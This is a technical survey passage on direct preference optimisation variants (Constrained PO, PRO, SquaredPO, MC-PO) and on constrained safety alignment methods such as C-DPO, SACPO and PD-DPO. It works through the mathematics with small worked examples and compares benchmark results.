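Constrained PO changes the target. The ranking analysis treats the soft version's offset as a constant, 2γ, so its target is δ_ref + 2γ/β. The hard version's target is about max(γ, δ_ref), which is never negative. The table compares the gaps that would be best with many labels, for β = 0.1 and Δr = 0.2. It uses a constant offset of 0.5 for the soft version, and γ = 1 with a large τ for the hard version.

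| Objective | Best gap if δ_ref = −3 | Best gap if δ_ref = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | −1 | 7 |
| Soft version | 4 | 12 |
| Hard constraint, solved exactly | 1 | 7 |
| Training loss of the hard version | 3 | 7 |

The soft version adjusts correctly ordered pairs as strongly as incorrectly ordered ones, whereas the hard version leaves correctly ordered pairs almost unchanged.

The comparison with ranking is less exact at ordinary settings, because at β = 0.1 the DPO loss has no sharp corner at δ_ref. A pair that has just reached this target is at the starting point of training, with half its maximum weight, and continues to improve. The limit also removes the soft version's correction, because 2γ/β shrinks to zero as β grows with γ fixed.

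HyPO, proposed by Yuan and colleagues, replaces δ_ref with max(0, δ_ref) and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. The resulting loss is the hard version with γ = 0 and no smoothing. For the pair in the example, HyPO trains on the policy's own gap, and for a pair with a positive reference gap it is identical to DPO. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* applies an extra penalty only while the current policy makes the preferred response less probable than the rejected one.

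A more drastic remedy is to drop the reference policy, as Contrastive PO does in its preference loss. SimPO, another method from 2024, also drops it and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. Without a reference policy, the best gap in total log-probability is Δr/β, which is always positive. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that removing the reference policy from DPO corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its outputs varied instead of for staying near a starting model.

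### Main results

Yang and colleagues tested the soft version by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the dataset they had used to measure violations. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a language model to judge answers to realistic requests. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
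|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.22 | 13.47 | 19.2 |
| Contrastive PO | 18.94 | 15.95 | 26.6 |
| IPO | 21.48 | 20.41 | 26.9 |
| DPO | 24.60 | 25.09 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 23.48 | 25.91 | 30.0 |
| Constrained PO | 25.15 | 26.57 | 32.6 |

Constrained PO came first on all three measures. On Arena-Hard it led DPO by 3.7 points, and their 90% confidence intervals do not overlap, though its interval does overlap with SimPO's. Its length-controlled lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.48 points, which is small enough to be chance on a set of 805 prompts.

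The method also did best on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a word limit. Its strict accuracy was 35.12%, compared with 34.01% for DPO, a difference of six prompts out of 541.

### Corrupted references and the choice of offset

In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference policy worse. They set aside 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses in that portion. They then trained from the corrupted model on the remaining pairs, with their original labels.

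| Data used for corruption | Pairs violating the condition | DPO, length-controlled win rate | Constrained PO, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

The strongest evidence for Constrained PO is its lead of 8 to 12 points. During training, the share of pairs in the undesirable space first rose under both methods, as gaps improved without reaching zero. The share then fell quickly under Constrained PO, while under DPO the gaps for many pairs remained just below zero.

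These scores cannot be compared with the main results, because the version of GPT-4 that judged AlpacaEval 2 had been withdrawn and the later tests used GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues do not report a GPT-4.1-judged score for DPO with an uncorrupted reference policy, so the effect of corruption on DPO is unknown. Constrained PO scored 33.97% without corruption when judged by GPT-4.1, and corruption lowered its score by between 6 and 10 points. More corruption also left fewer training pairs, which may explain part of the decline.

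The two scores for Constrained PO with γ = 0.25 come from different sets of answers as well as different judges. The average answer was 1,879 characters long in the main results and 1,702 in the later tests, and the choice of judge cannot affect the length of the answers.

The later tests also varied γ, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| γ | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
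| 0.10 | 20.45 | 26.46 |
| 0.15 | 20.87 | 26.32 |
| 0.20 | 27.08 | 32.56 |
| 0.25 | 28.36 | 33.97 |
| 0.30 | 26.31 | 31.40 |
| 0.35 | 26.10 | 30.92 |
| 0.40 | 27.53 | 32.87 |

Results were similar from 0.20 upwards, but the length-controlled rate jumped by more than six points between 0.15 and 0.20. Such a small change in the offset should have a small effect, so this jump may partly reflect variation between training runs. If runs vary that much, the differences in the main results are even less certain. The sweep also omits γ = 0, which would have supplied the missing DPO score.

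A larger offset and a lower β both keep pairs influential for longer, so DPO with a lower β might provide some of the same benefit, particularly when the reference policy is poor. Comparing the methods with β tuned separately for each would show how much the offset itself contributes.

In the last comparison, Yang and colleagues used the DPO loss but replaced negative reference gaps with zero, as HyPO does. This clipped version had a length-controlled win rate of 23.86%, about ten points below Constrained PO. They conclude that their offset does more than prevent negative targets. Yuan and colleagues, however, report an average relative improvement of 41.2% for HyPO over DPO, using base and instruction-tuned models from two families.

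Yang and colleagues did not test the hard version, which they list as a limitation. The results for clipping are the closest evidence, because the clipped loss is nearly the same as the hard version's loss when γ is small compared with typical reference gaps. One set of clipping results suggests the hard version would do much worse than the soft one, and the other suggests it would clearly improve on DPO.

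## Controlling responses that are not in the data

Constrained PO changes which of the two responses in a pair is more probable, but both can still lose probability to unlabelled responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites a case from Razin and colleagues in which DPO could lead Gemma-2B-IT to explain how a terrorist organisation might infiltrate a government agency.

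### A third response

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: the preferred one, the rejected one and a third that no labeller has seen. With β = 1, policies A and B below have the same margin, 2.20, and the same DPO loss, 0.105.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Policy A | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

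Under policy B, the third response has gained all the probability the pair lost. The identity version of C2-DPO would exclude policy B because the constraint holds the pair's total at 0.6. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to a lack of normalisation in the implicit reward, and adds a term that also aims to conserve each pair's total probability.

### The two parts of the DPO loss

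Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show that the DPO loss has two parts, only one of which needs labels. For a single pair, let u be β times the margin. Since log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u,

−log σ(u) = −u/2 + [−½ log σ(u) − ½ log σ(−u)]

The first part, the optimiser, raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, both with a constant weight of β/2. The part in brackets, the regulariser, stays the same if the two responses are swapped, so it doesn't depend on the preference label. It equals the loss on a pair on which judges are evenly split, and it moves the margin back towards zero. In the worked pair from the derivation of DPO, u is 0.5. The optimiser has a weight of 0.05 and the regulariser has a weight of 0.012 in the opposite direction, so the pair's net weight is 0.038.

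With many responses to a prompt, the optimiser becomes a sum over single responses:

−β × average of s(y) × log π(y|x)

Here s(y) is the response's average win rate minus ½. The optimiser needs only a score for each response, so the method also works with ratings of single responses.

In theory, the regulariser covers every pair of possible responses and reaches its minimum only when the policy equals the reference policy. Standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs. For each labelled pair, it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so both responses can lose probability without increasing it. Comparing each of them with the third response as well would remove this freedom, because the third response gains the probability they lose.

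Guo and colleagues prove that the full regulariser determines the likelihoods, provided an optimum exists. Every unlabelled response ends with the same multiple, C, of its reference probability. Labelled responses with positive scores end above C times their reference probability, and those with negative scores end below it. If the prompt has just one labelled pair, the preferred response therefore has the highest ratio of final to reference probability, and the rejected response has the lowest. Since probabilities sum to 1, the preferred response must become more likely and the rejected response less likely.

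### The hyper response

No one can compute a sum over all possible responses, and generating extra samples is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training. Guo and colleagues instead merge all the unlabelled responses into one item, the hyper response H. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. DPO already computes the probabilities of the labelled responses, so this adds negligible computation. They prove that merging doesn't change the optimal probabilities of the labelled responses.

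They call the method proximalized preference optimisation (PRO). Its version for pairs, PRO-P, has the loss

−log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l) − ½ Σ_y [log σ(r̂_y − r̂_H) + log σ(r̂_H − r̂_y)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and the sum runs over the two labelled responses. (The formula in the paper's appendix lacks the leading minus sign.) PRO-P is thus DPO with two imaginary ties added, one between each labelled response and H.

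In the three-response example, H is the third response. The loss is 2.08 for the reference policy, 1.83 for policy A and 3.36 for policy B, so displacement now raises the loss above its starting value. The loss is lowest when the three responses have probabilities of 0.54, 0.12 and 0.34. Unlike plain DPO, PRO-P has a finite optimum with a single label. At that optimum, the policy predicts the label with a probability of 0.82 for any value of β. This probability lies between the targets of IPO and conservative DPO with ε = 0.1.

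The loss has a finite optimum only if the regulariser is strong enough, because the optimiser term alone keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. For pairwise data, a coefficient α of at least 1/η² is sufficient, where η is the share of the regulariser's weight on labelled responses. PRO-P uses η = 2/3, which gives α = 2.25.

The imaginary ties amount to a guess about quality. Suppose the third response is as good as the preferred one, and both have a reward 2.20 higher than the rejected one. The best policy under RLHF would then give the preferred response a probability of 0.41, the rejected one 0.05 and the third 0.55. The third response should therefore gain probability, but PRO-P lowers it.

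With full-length responses, H hardly matters. The worked pair has reference probabilities of e⁻⁴² and e⁻⁴⁷, so the probability of H is 1 to 18 decimal places, and remains so even if the probabilities of both responses fall to zero. Guo and colleagues therefore set r̂_H to zero in all their reported experiments. The loss is then the DPO loss plus a penalty that pulls each implicit reward towards zero. For a pair with one label, it is lowest at implicit rewards of 0.76 and −0.76, similar to SPPO's 0.5 and −0.5. If both log-probabilities in the worked pair fall by 20, this loss rises from 1.88 to 2.77, while the DPO loss doesn't change.

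In practice, PRO controls the labelled responses but not how the others share the remaining probability. Guo and colleagues accept this loss of detail, arguing that the fixed total stops any one response's probability from growing indefinitely and that most unlabelled responses start with extremely low probabilities. But a total close to 1 is a weak limit, since a single repetitive text could take nearly all of it. Fixing the total for H also does not rule out the squeezing effect, which favours the outputs that are already most likely, or the "valley collapse" described by Mouiche and Bahi, in which already improbable responses lose disproportionately.

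### Experiments with PRO

Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia-6.9B for one epoch on about 170,000 preference pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness. With β = 0.1, DPO's responses became much longer during training, and its win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell substantially. Under PRO, response length and win rate both stayed close to their values at the first evaluation. KTO, which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, also deteriorated, and its average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6.

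They then trained Mistral-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback. PRO-B is the version of PRO for single responses with a binary label.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval (%) | ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.69 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 51.54 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 61.77 |
| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 55.38 |
| PRO-P | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 61.26 |
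| PRO-B | 20.46 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 59.81 |

The clearest gain over DPO was in following explicit instructions (IFEval), while DPO scored slightly higher on science questions (ARC). Each score is the best from a range of β values, which probably inflates all the trained models' results a little.

Another experiment removed 99% of the desirable responses from the first dataset. With α = 2.5, PRO-B had a win rate of 5.57%, and its output was full of repeated and meaningless tokens. Increasing β tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but increasing α to 17.5 raised the win rate to 57.21%, above the 53.37% achieved with the full dataset. α sets the regulariser's maximum pull, and β sets how quickly the pull reaches that maximum as the policy moves.

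### Choosing a different divergence

PRO keeps DPO's implicit reward, which comes from the KL penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty itself. It uses the general form

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × f(t_y), where t_y = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

and f is a function with f(1) = 0. KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t. Repeating the derivation of DPO gives

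loss = −average of log σ(β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l))

where f′ is the slope of f. For KL, f′(t) = log t + 1, and the 1 cancels to leave the DPO loss.

The derivation is valid only if f′(t) falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero (assuming f′ has a limit there). It equates the marginal value of probability for two responses, which requires the best policy to give both of them some probability. An infinitely steep slope ensures that it does. The chi-squared divergence, f(t) = ½(t − 1)², does not meet this condition because its slope at zero is −1, so the best policy would give a sufficiently poor response zero probability. Earlier work also required f to be convex, but the paper proves that this is unnecessary.

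To resist displacement, f must also have its minimum at t = 1 or above, because the weaker objective behind the same loss penalises only the dataset's responses. Suppose an unlabelled response is at least as good as a labelled one. Moving probability to it loses no reward, and reduces the penalty until t for the labelled response reaches the minimum of f. If that minimum is at c, where c is at most 1, the labelled response keeps at most c times its reference probability.

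The value of c is 0.37 for KL and 0.57 for χPO, a 2025 method that adds KL to the chi-squared divergence. The function f(t) = ½(log t)² has its minimum at exactly 1. The table shows the best policies under this objective when the third response is as good as the preferred one, with β = 1 and the same rewards as before.

| Penalty | Preferred | Rejected | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
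| χPO | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| ½(log t)² | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The last penalty keeps the preferred response at its reference probability, so the third response gains only the probability that the rejected one loses. If the third response were better than the preferred one, the preferred response would lose probability under all three penalties. The second property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for preferred responses to keep their probability.

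### SquaredPO

Using f(t) = ½(log t)² gives the SquaredPO loss:

−average of log σ(β_w × log-ratio(y_w) − β_l × log-ratio(y_l)), where β_y = β × π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)

The method is DPO with a separate coefficient for each response, and this coefficient doubles when the response's probability halves. The paper argues that this counteracts displacement, because a preferred response is regularised more strongly as it loses probability.

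However, the rejected response's coefficient also rises, usually faster. In the three-response example with β = 1, the expression inside σ is 8.4 for policy A and 98 for policy B, so the loss is slightly lower for policy B, the displaced policy. The protection seems to arise because a pair soon stops affecting training. With β = 0.01 and the preferred response at its reference probability, the predicted probability of the label reaches 0.999 when the rejected response's log-ratio is −5. Plain DPO would need a margin of 742 to reach the same probability. Because (log t)/t peaks at t = e, SquaredPO's loss also pushes a preferred response back down once it is more than 2.7 times as probable as under the reference policy.

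The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 92,900 pairs of Reddit summaries with β = 0.01. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but its model was barely better than the starting one. After a single epoch, the three methods were nearly equal on general benchmarks. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, for example, SquaredPO scored 29.2% and DPO 29.6%. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. But SquaredPO's loss flattens much sooner at the same β, so DPO with a higher β or a shorter run might have avoided the decline too.

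Displacement was less persistent under SquaredPO than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For the small Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO.

SquaredPO needs only the log-probabilities that DPO already uses, so it takes about as much compute, and it adds no setting to tune. The code does have to cap the exponent in β_y (at 50 in these experiments) to prevent overflow. All the runs used four A100 GPUs and LoRA, which fine-tunes with fewer resources by training small added matrices instead of the full model.

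### Estimating the normalising constant

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, return to maximum likelihood. They define a probability model over all responses,

p(y|x) = μ(y|x) × exp(r̂(x, y)) / Z_μ(x)

where μ is a distribution that one can sample from and Z_μ(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the policy, the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response is

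−r̂(x, y_w) + log Z_μ(x)

The first term raises the preferred response. The second pushes down every response, including unlabelled ones, in proportion to its probability under p.

Since Z_μ(x) is a sum over all responses, they estimate it from the preferred response and M samples from μ:

loss = −log [exp(r̂_w) / (exp(r̂_w) + Σ_i exp(r̂_i))]

With M = 1, this is the DPO loss. In this view, the rejected response is a single sample for estimating the constant, and one sample gives a poor estimate. The choice of μ also matters, because a response that μ never produces doesn't enter Z_μ. If μ is the distribution of rejected responses, the exact objective has the same optimum as the formula Pan and colleagues derived for DPO.

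In the three-response example, using both the rejected and the third response as samples gives a loss of 1.10 for the reference policy, 0.51 for policy A and 2.15 for policy B. The loss falls towards zero as the probabilities of both responses approach zero. The method therefore treats the third response as worse than the preferred one, which is right only if judges would rank it that way.

Contrastive divergence, an older technique for estimating such constants, favours samples that are likely under the current model. Chen and colleagues apply it in MC-PO, which needs several candidate responses to each prompt. At every step, MC-PO draws a rejected response from the candidates with probability proportional to exp(r̂). Under policy B with β = 1, the third response is 67.5 times as likely to be drawn as the original rejected one. With the same response probabilities but β = 0.1, it is only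 1.5 times as likely.

MC-PO works from a fixed list of candidates, so it cannot lower the probability of a response outside that list. An online version, OnMC-PO, generates new candidates from the current policy at three points in training, and a larger model picks the best as the preferred response. The new candidates can include responses that the policy has only recently begun to produce. Chen and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate for log Z_μ is unbiased when the preferred response is a sample from p. OnMC-PO only approximates that condition, because its preferred response is the best of several samples from the policy.

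The table gives win rates against GPT-4's answers, averaged over three training runs. The first model was trained on ranked answers from several language models, and the second on its own answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 33.74% | 60.25% | 64.22% | 75.88% |
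| MC-PO | 35.84% | 63.77% | 66.90% | 76.71% |
| OnMC-PO | 39.70% | 64.21% | 72.63% | 77.71% |

The gains from MC-PO were modest, particularly for the second model, whose candidates were very similar. Much of the online version's advantage seems to come from fresh data. For the second model, online DPO with randomly chosen rejected responses also reached 72.63% on AlpacaEval 2, although it scored only 73.28% on Arena-Hard.

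Favouring rejected responses that the policy rates highly is risky because some of them closely resemble the preferred response, and similar pairs can cause severe displacement. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case by swapping two tokens in each preferred response and adding the near-copy to the candidates. When DPO always used the near-copy as the rejected response, the first model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.08%. Choosing candidates at random gave 23.62%, and MC-PO gave 28.98%, below its 35.84% without the near-copies.

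MC-PO takes about 30% longer to train than DPO, and each run used eight A100 GPUs. Producing and ranking several candidates per prompt adds computation. Using three rejected responses at a time instead of one raised the first model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.84% to 37.40%. When the rejected responses were chosen at random, the same change raised it only from 33.74% to 34.36%. Pairing the preferred response with every candidate and running ordinary DPO took four times as long and reached 34.18%.

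## Adding a limit on harm or cost

A response can be both helpful and harmful, such as accurate instructions for a crime. Annotators who give a single preference label then have to weigh one quality against the other. Developers can instead collect two sets of comparisons, one recording which response is more helpful and the other which is more harmful. They then train the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm under a limit.

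### The constrained objective

A cost c(x, y) measures harm in the way that r(x, y) measures helpfulness. The Bradley-Terry model applies again: the probability that a judge calls response A more harmful than response B is σ(c(x, A) − c(x, B)). As with rewards, comparisons determine only differences, but a limit needs a fixed zero. Developers therefore also ask whether each response is safe on its own, and set the scale so that unsafe responses have positive costs. With a limit of zero, the task is to

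maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0

Both expectations are averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this problem by training a reward model and a cost model and then running PPO while adjusting a Lagrange multiplier λ. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λc(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), with λ ≥ 0

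For a fixed λ, this is the ordinary RLHF objective with r − λc as the reward, so the best policy has the same exponential form as before:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a risky one with a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, and a cautious one with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 1.

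| λ | r − λc, risky | r − λc, cautious | Probability of risky response | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| 0.564 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | −0.64 |

The constrained optimum is the middle row, where the expected cost equals the limit.

As in DPO, Z_λ(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so a DPO-style loss is possible. However, this loss needs preferences based on r − λc, and no labeller has compared the responses that way.

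### Relabelling the pairs

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, create the missing labels. Their method, constrained DPO (C-DPO), uses trained reward and cost models to score both responses in every pair. It then draws a new preference label for each pair, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model for r − λc. In the example above, the risky response is labelled as preferred 73% of the time at λ = 0 but only 12% at λ = 1. Training on the new labels with ordinary DPO gives a policy for that λ. If the policy's expected cost is over the limit, the method raises λ and repeats the labelling and training.

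C-DPO avoids reinforcement learning, but it needs two extra models and a new DPO run for each λ. *BSO* (2026) describes a related method, CAN, which finds the best λ before training any policy and so relabels the pairs only once. It can do this because the highest value of the Lagrangian for a given λ is the average of β log Z_λ(x), which a developer can estimate from reference-policy samples scored by the reward and cost models.

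### Training in stages

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid both the extra models and the relabelling. Their method, SACPO, relies on the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp((r − λc)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(−λc/β)

The first factor turns the reference policy into π_r, the best policy for reward alone, and the second turns π_r into π_λ. Stage one is therefore DPO on the helpfulness pairs. Stage two is DPO on the harm pairs, with the safer response preferred, π_r as the reference policy and β/λ in place of β. The two datasets need not share prompts. The argument works only for the KL penalty, since other divergences don't give an exponential.

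In theory, the order of the stages makes no difference. In the experiments, both orders gave broadly similar models, but the results differed noticeably at some settings. One likely reason is that, with one label per pair, the strength of each DPO stage depends partly on how long it runs, so λ only roughly determines the balance between helpfulness and safety.

SACPO has no procedure for finding λ. The bounds that Wachi and colleagues prove on lost reward and excess cost grow exponentially with the error in λ. With β = 0.1 and a bound of 1 on the size of the reward and cost parameters, an error of 0.5 contributes a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In practice, they train one model with a deliberately large λ and average its weights with those of π_r. Trying several mixing ratios takes much less compute than training a model for each λ, but there is no proof that the averaged model is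 close to any π_λ.

The SACPO experiments used Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. SACPO with DPO in both stages beat Safe RLHF on both measures. Replacing DPO with KTO in the safety stage gave much worse results.

### Primal-dual DPO

*Primal-Dual Direct Preference Optimization for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) adds a way to learn λ. Its algorithm, PD-DPO, alternates between improving the policy (the primal variable) and adjusting the multiplier λ (the dual variable).

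1. Run standard DPO on the helpfulness pairs to obtain π_r.
2. With the current multiplier λ_k, train a policy π_k on the harm pairs with an adjusted loss.
3. Sample N responses from π_k and ask annotators M times whether each one is safe. The model assumes that they call a response unsafe with probability σ(c), so the log-odds of the "unsafe" share estimate its cost. If 2 of 10 answers are "unsafe", the estimate is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The average over all N responses is the estimated cost of the policy, c̃_k.
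4. Set λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η × c̃_k, where η is the step size, and move the result to the nearest end of the range from 0 to 2ρ if it falls outside. The number ρ is a known upper bound on the best multiplier.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, return a policy that mixes π_1 to π_K in equal parts.

To derive the adjusted loss, Du and colleagues solve the formula for π_λ for the cost instead of the reward:

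c(x, y) = (1/λ) × [r(x, y) − β × log-ratio(y) − β log Z_λ(x)]

They substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model for harm comparisons, where Z_λ(x) cancels. The unknown reward difference remains, but π_r supplies it, since it equals β times the margin of π_r over the reference policy. If y_s is the safer response and y_h the more harmful one, the result simplifies to

loss = −average of log σ((β/λ) × [log(π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − log(π(y_h|x)/π_r(y_h|x))])

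The original reference policy cancels, leaving exactly the loss of SACPO's second stage. PD-DPO adds the search for λ and the analysis of its error.

In the two-response example, suppose λ starts at 1 and the step size is 0.5. The expected cost is −0.64, so the policy is safer than the limit requires, and one multiplier update lowers λ to 1 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.68. The best policy for the new λ gives the risky response a probability of 0.26 instead of 0.12, and the expected cost rises to −0.22. Further updates bring λ closer to 0.564. A later revision of the paper keeps λ above a small positive minimum because the loss divides by λ.

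### Bounds on lost reward and excess cost

Let f(π) be the expected reward minus the KL penalty, g(π) the expected cost, and π* the best policy that meets the limit. The paper's first version proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture π_out satisfies

f(π*) − f(π_out) = O(λ₁C/√K + B)

g(π_out) = O((C/(ρ√K)) × [(λ₁ − 2ρ)²/λ₁ + λ₁] + B/ρ)

Here λ₁ is the starting multiplier, C is the largest possible size of a cost, and O(·) leaves out constant factors. The terms in 1/√K come from the search for λ, and halving them takes four times as many rounds. B combines errors in the cost estimates, which shrink as N and M grow, with errors in inferring rewards and costs from preference pairs. These inference errors shrink only if the pairs cover the responses that π* and the trained policies produce.

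The proof assumes that both kinds of comparison follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards and costs are bounded. It also assumes Slater's condition, which is that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. A policy that refuses every harmful request would usually qualify.

The most restrictive assumption is that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response. B then contains a factor that grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs, a number that is extremely large for a language model. The result shows that the procedure is sound in principle, but a developer can't use it to predict how far a real model might exceed its limit.

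The guarantee also covers the mixture, not the final policy, π_K. Individual policies in the mixture may exceed the limit as long as others make up for it. Serving the mixture would mean storing every π_k and picking one at random for each prompt, but developers normally deploy the last model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is stricter and requires every policy run during training to meet the harm limits. This matters when people have to read and label the intermediate policies' output.

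An online version, O-PD-DPO, collects new comparisons in every round and adds a bonus for responses that the data cover poorly, which removes the dependence on coverage. Du and colleagues tested it only in a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 responses.

### Experiments with PD-DPO

The first experiments used Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. PD-DPO produced the most helpful of the four models compared. A model trained with Safe RLHF was safer, but its training did not fit on the single 96-gigabyte GPU that PD-DPO used.

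The revised paper adds two more starting models. It also adds PD-IPO, which replaces rewards and costs with probabilities of winning a comparison and uses a squared loss like IPO's. Separate cost and reward models produced the scores in the table. Safety is the average cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better on both measures.

| Training | Llama3-8B safety | Llama3-8B helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B safety | Qwen2.5-7B helpfulness |
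|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.92 | −5.27 | 3.19 | −0.18 |
| SACPO | −0.22 | −1.39 | 6.83 | 2.29 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | 5.64 | 3.57 | 5.13 | 4.83 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.63 | 2.65 | 8.33 | 1.73 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.07 | 6.20 | 17.11 | 3.19 |

Raising λ made responses safer but less helpful, as the theory predicts. The comparison with SACPO is harder to interpret. The SACPO runs used β/λ = 0.025, which corresponds to λ = 4, and with λ fixed the two methods have the same loss. The gap of nearly 14 points in safety on Llama3-8B must therefore come mostly from other differences in training. One possible cause is batch size. SACPO's was four times as large, so it made about a quarter as many updates at the same learning rate. PD-IPO's lead is partly due to richer feedback, since it estimated each response's chance of winning from 1,000 comparisons. Each result comes from a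 single training run.

All of these runs kept λ fixed. The adaptive version started from the Alpaca model trained with λ = 2 and ran for only 20 steps, during which λ rose and then fell. It reused 1,024 labelled pairs from the dataset instead of collecting fresh safety labels, and weighted each response by the ratio of its current probability to its reference probability. If likelihood displacement lowers the probability of all these responses, their weights shrink, and the estimate poorly reflects what the policy now produces.

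The limit was also hard to set. Raising it from 1.16 to 1.40 cut the safety score from 12.2 to 0.8 and raised the helpfulness score from 1.4 to 8.1. In theory, a cost of 1.2 means that 77% of annotators would call a response unsafe, yet the model trained with that limit had a safety score of 10.1. The limit was evidently not on the theoretical scale, so a developer would have to tune it by trial and error, much like λ.

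### Average cost and single responses

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce very harmful responses. In the two-response example, the constrained optimum has an expected cost of zero but gives the risky response a third of the time, because the negative cost of the cautious response offsets the positive cost of the risky one. If costs were never negative, an average of at most τ would limit the share of responses with a cost of t or more to τ/t, but this bound doesn't hold when costs can be negative.

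Liu, Zheng and Sun measured the costs of five responses to each of 2,000 prompts, with a cost limit of zero. The models they used were based on Llama-2-7B, except the Safe RLHF model, which started from Alpaca-7B.

| Training | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
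| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

They call the last model optimal because it has the higher reward of the two C-DPO models and still meets the limit. If the ± figures are standard deviations and costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of its responses have a positive cost, and about 26% have a cost above 10. Under the same assumptions, about 22% of responses from the λ = 1 model have a positive cost.

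The average also runs over prompts, so good behaviour on common requests can hide failures on rare ones, and a policy that meets the limit on one mix of prompts may break it on another. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, find that a model can look safe on average but be relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. They constrain each category separately. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other replacements for the average, including HC-RLHF, which requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

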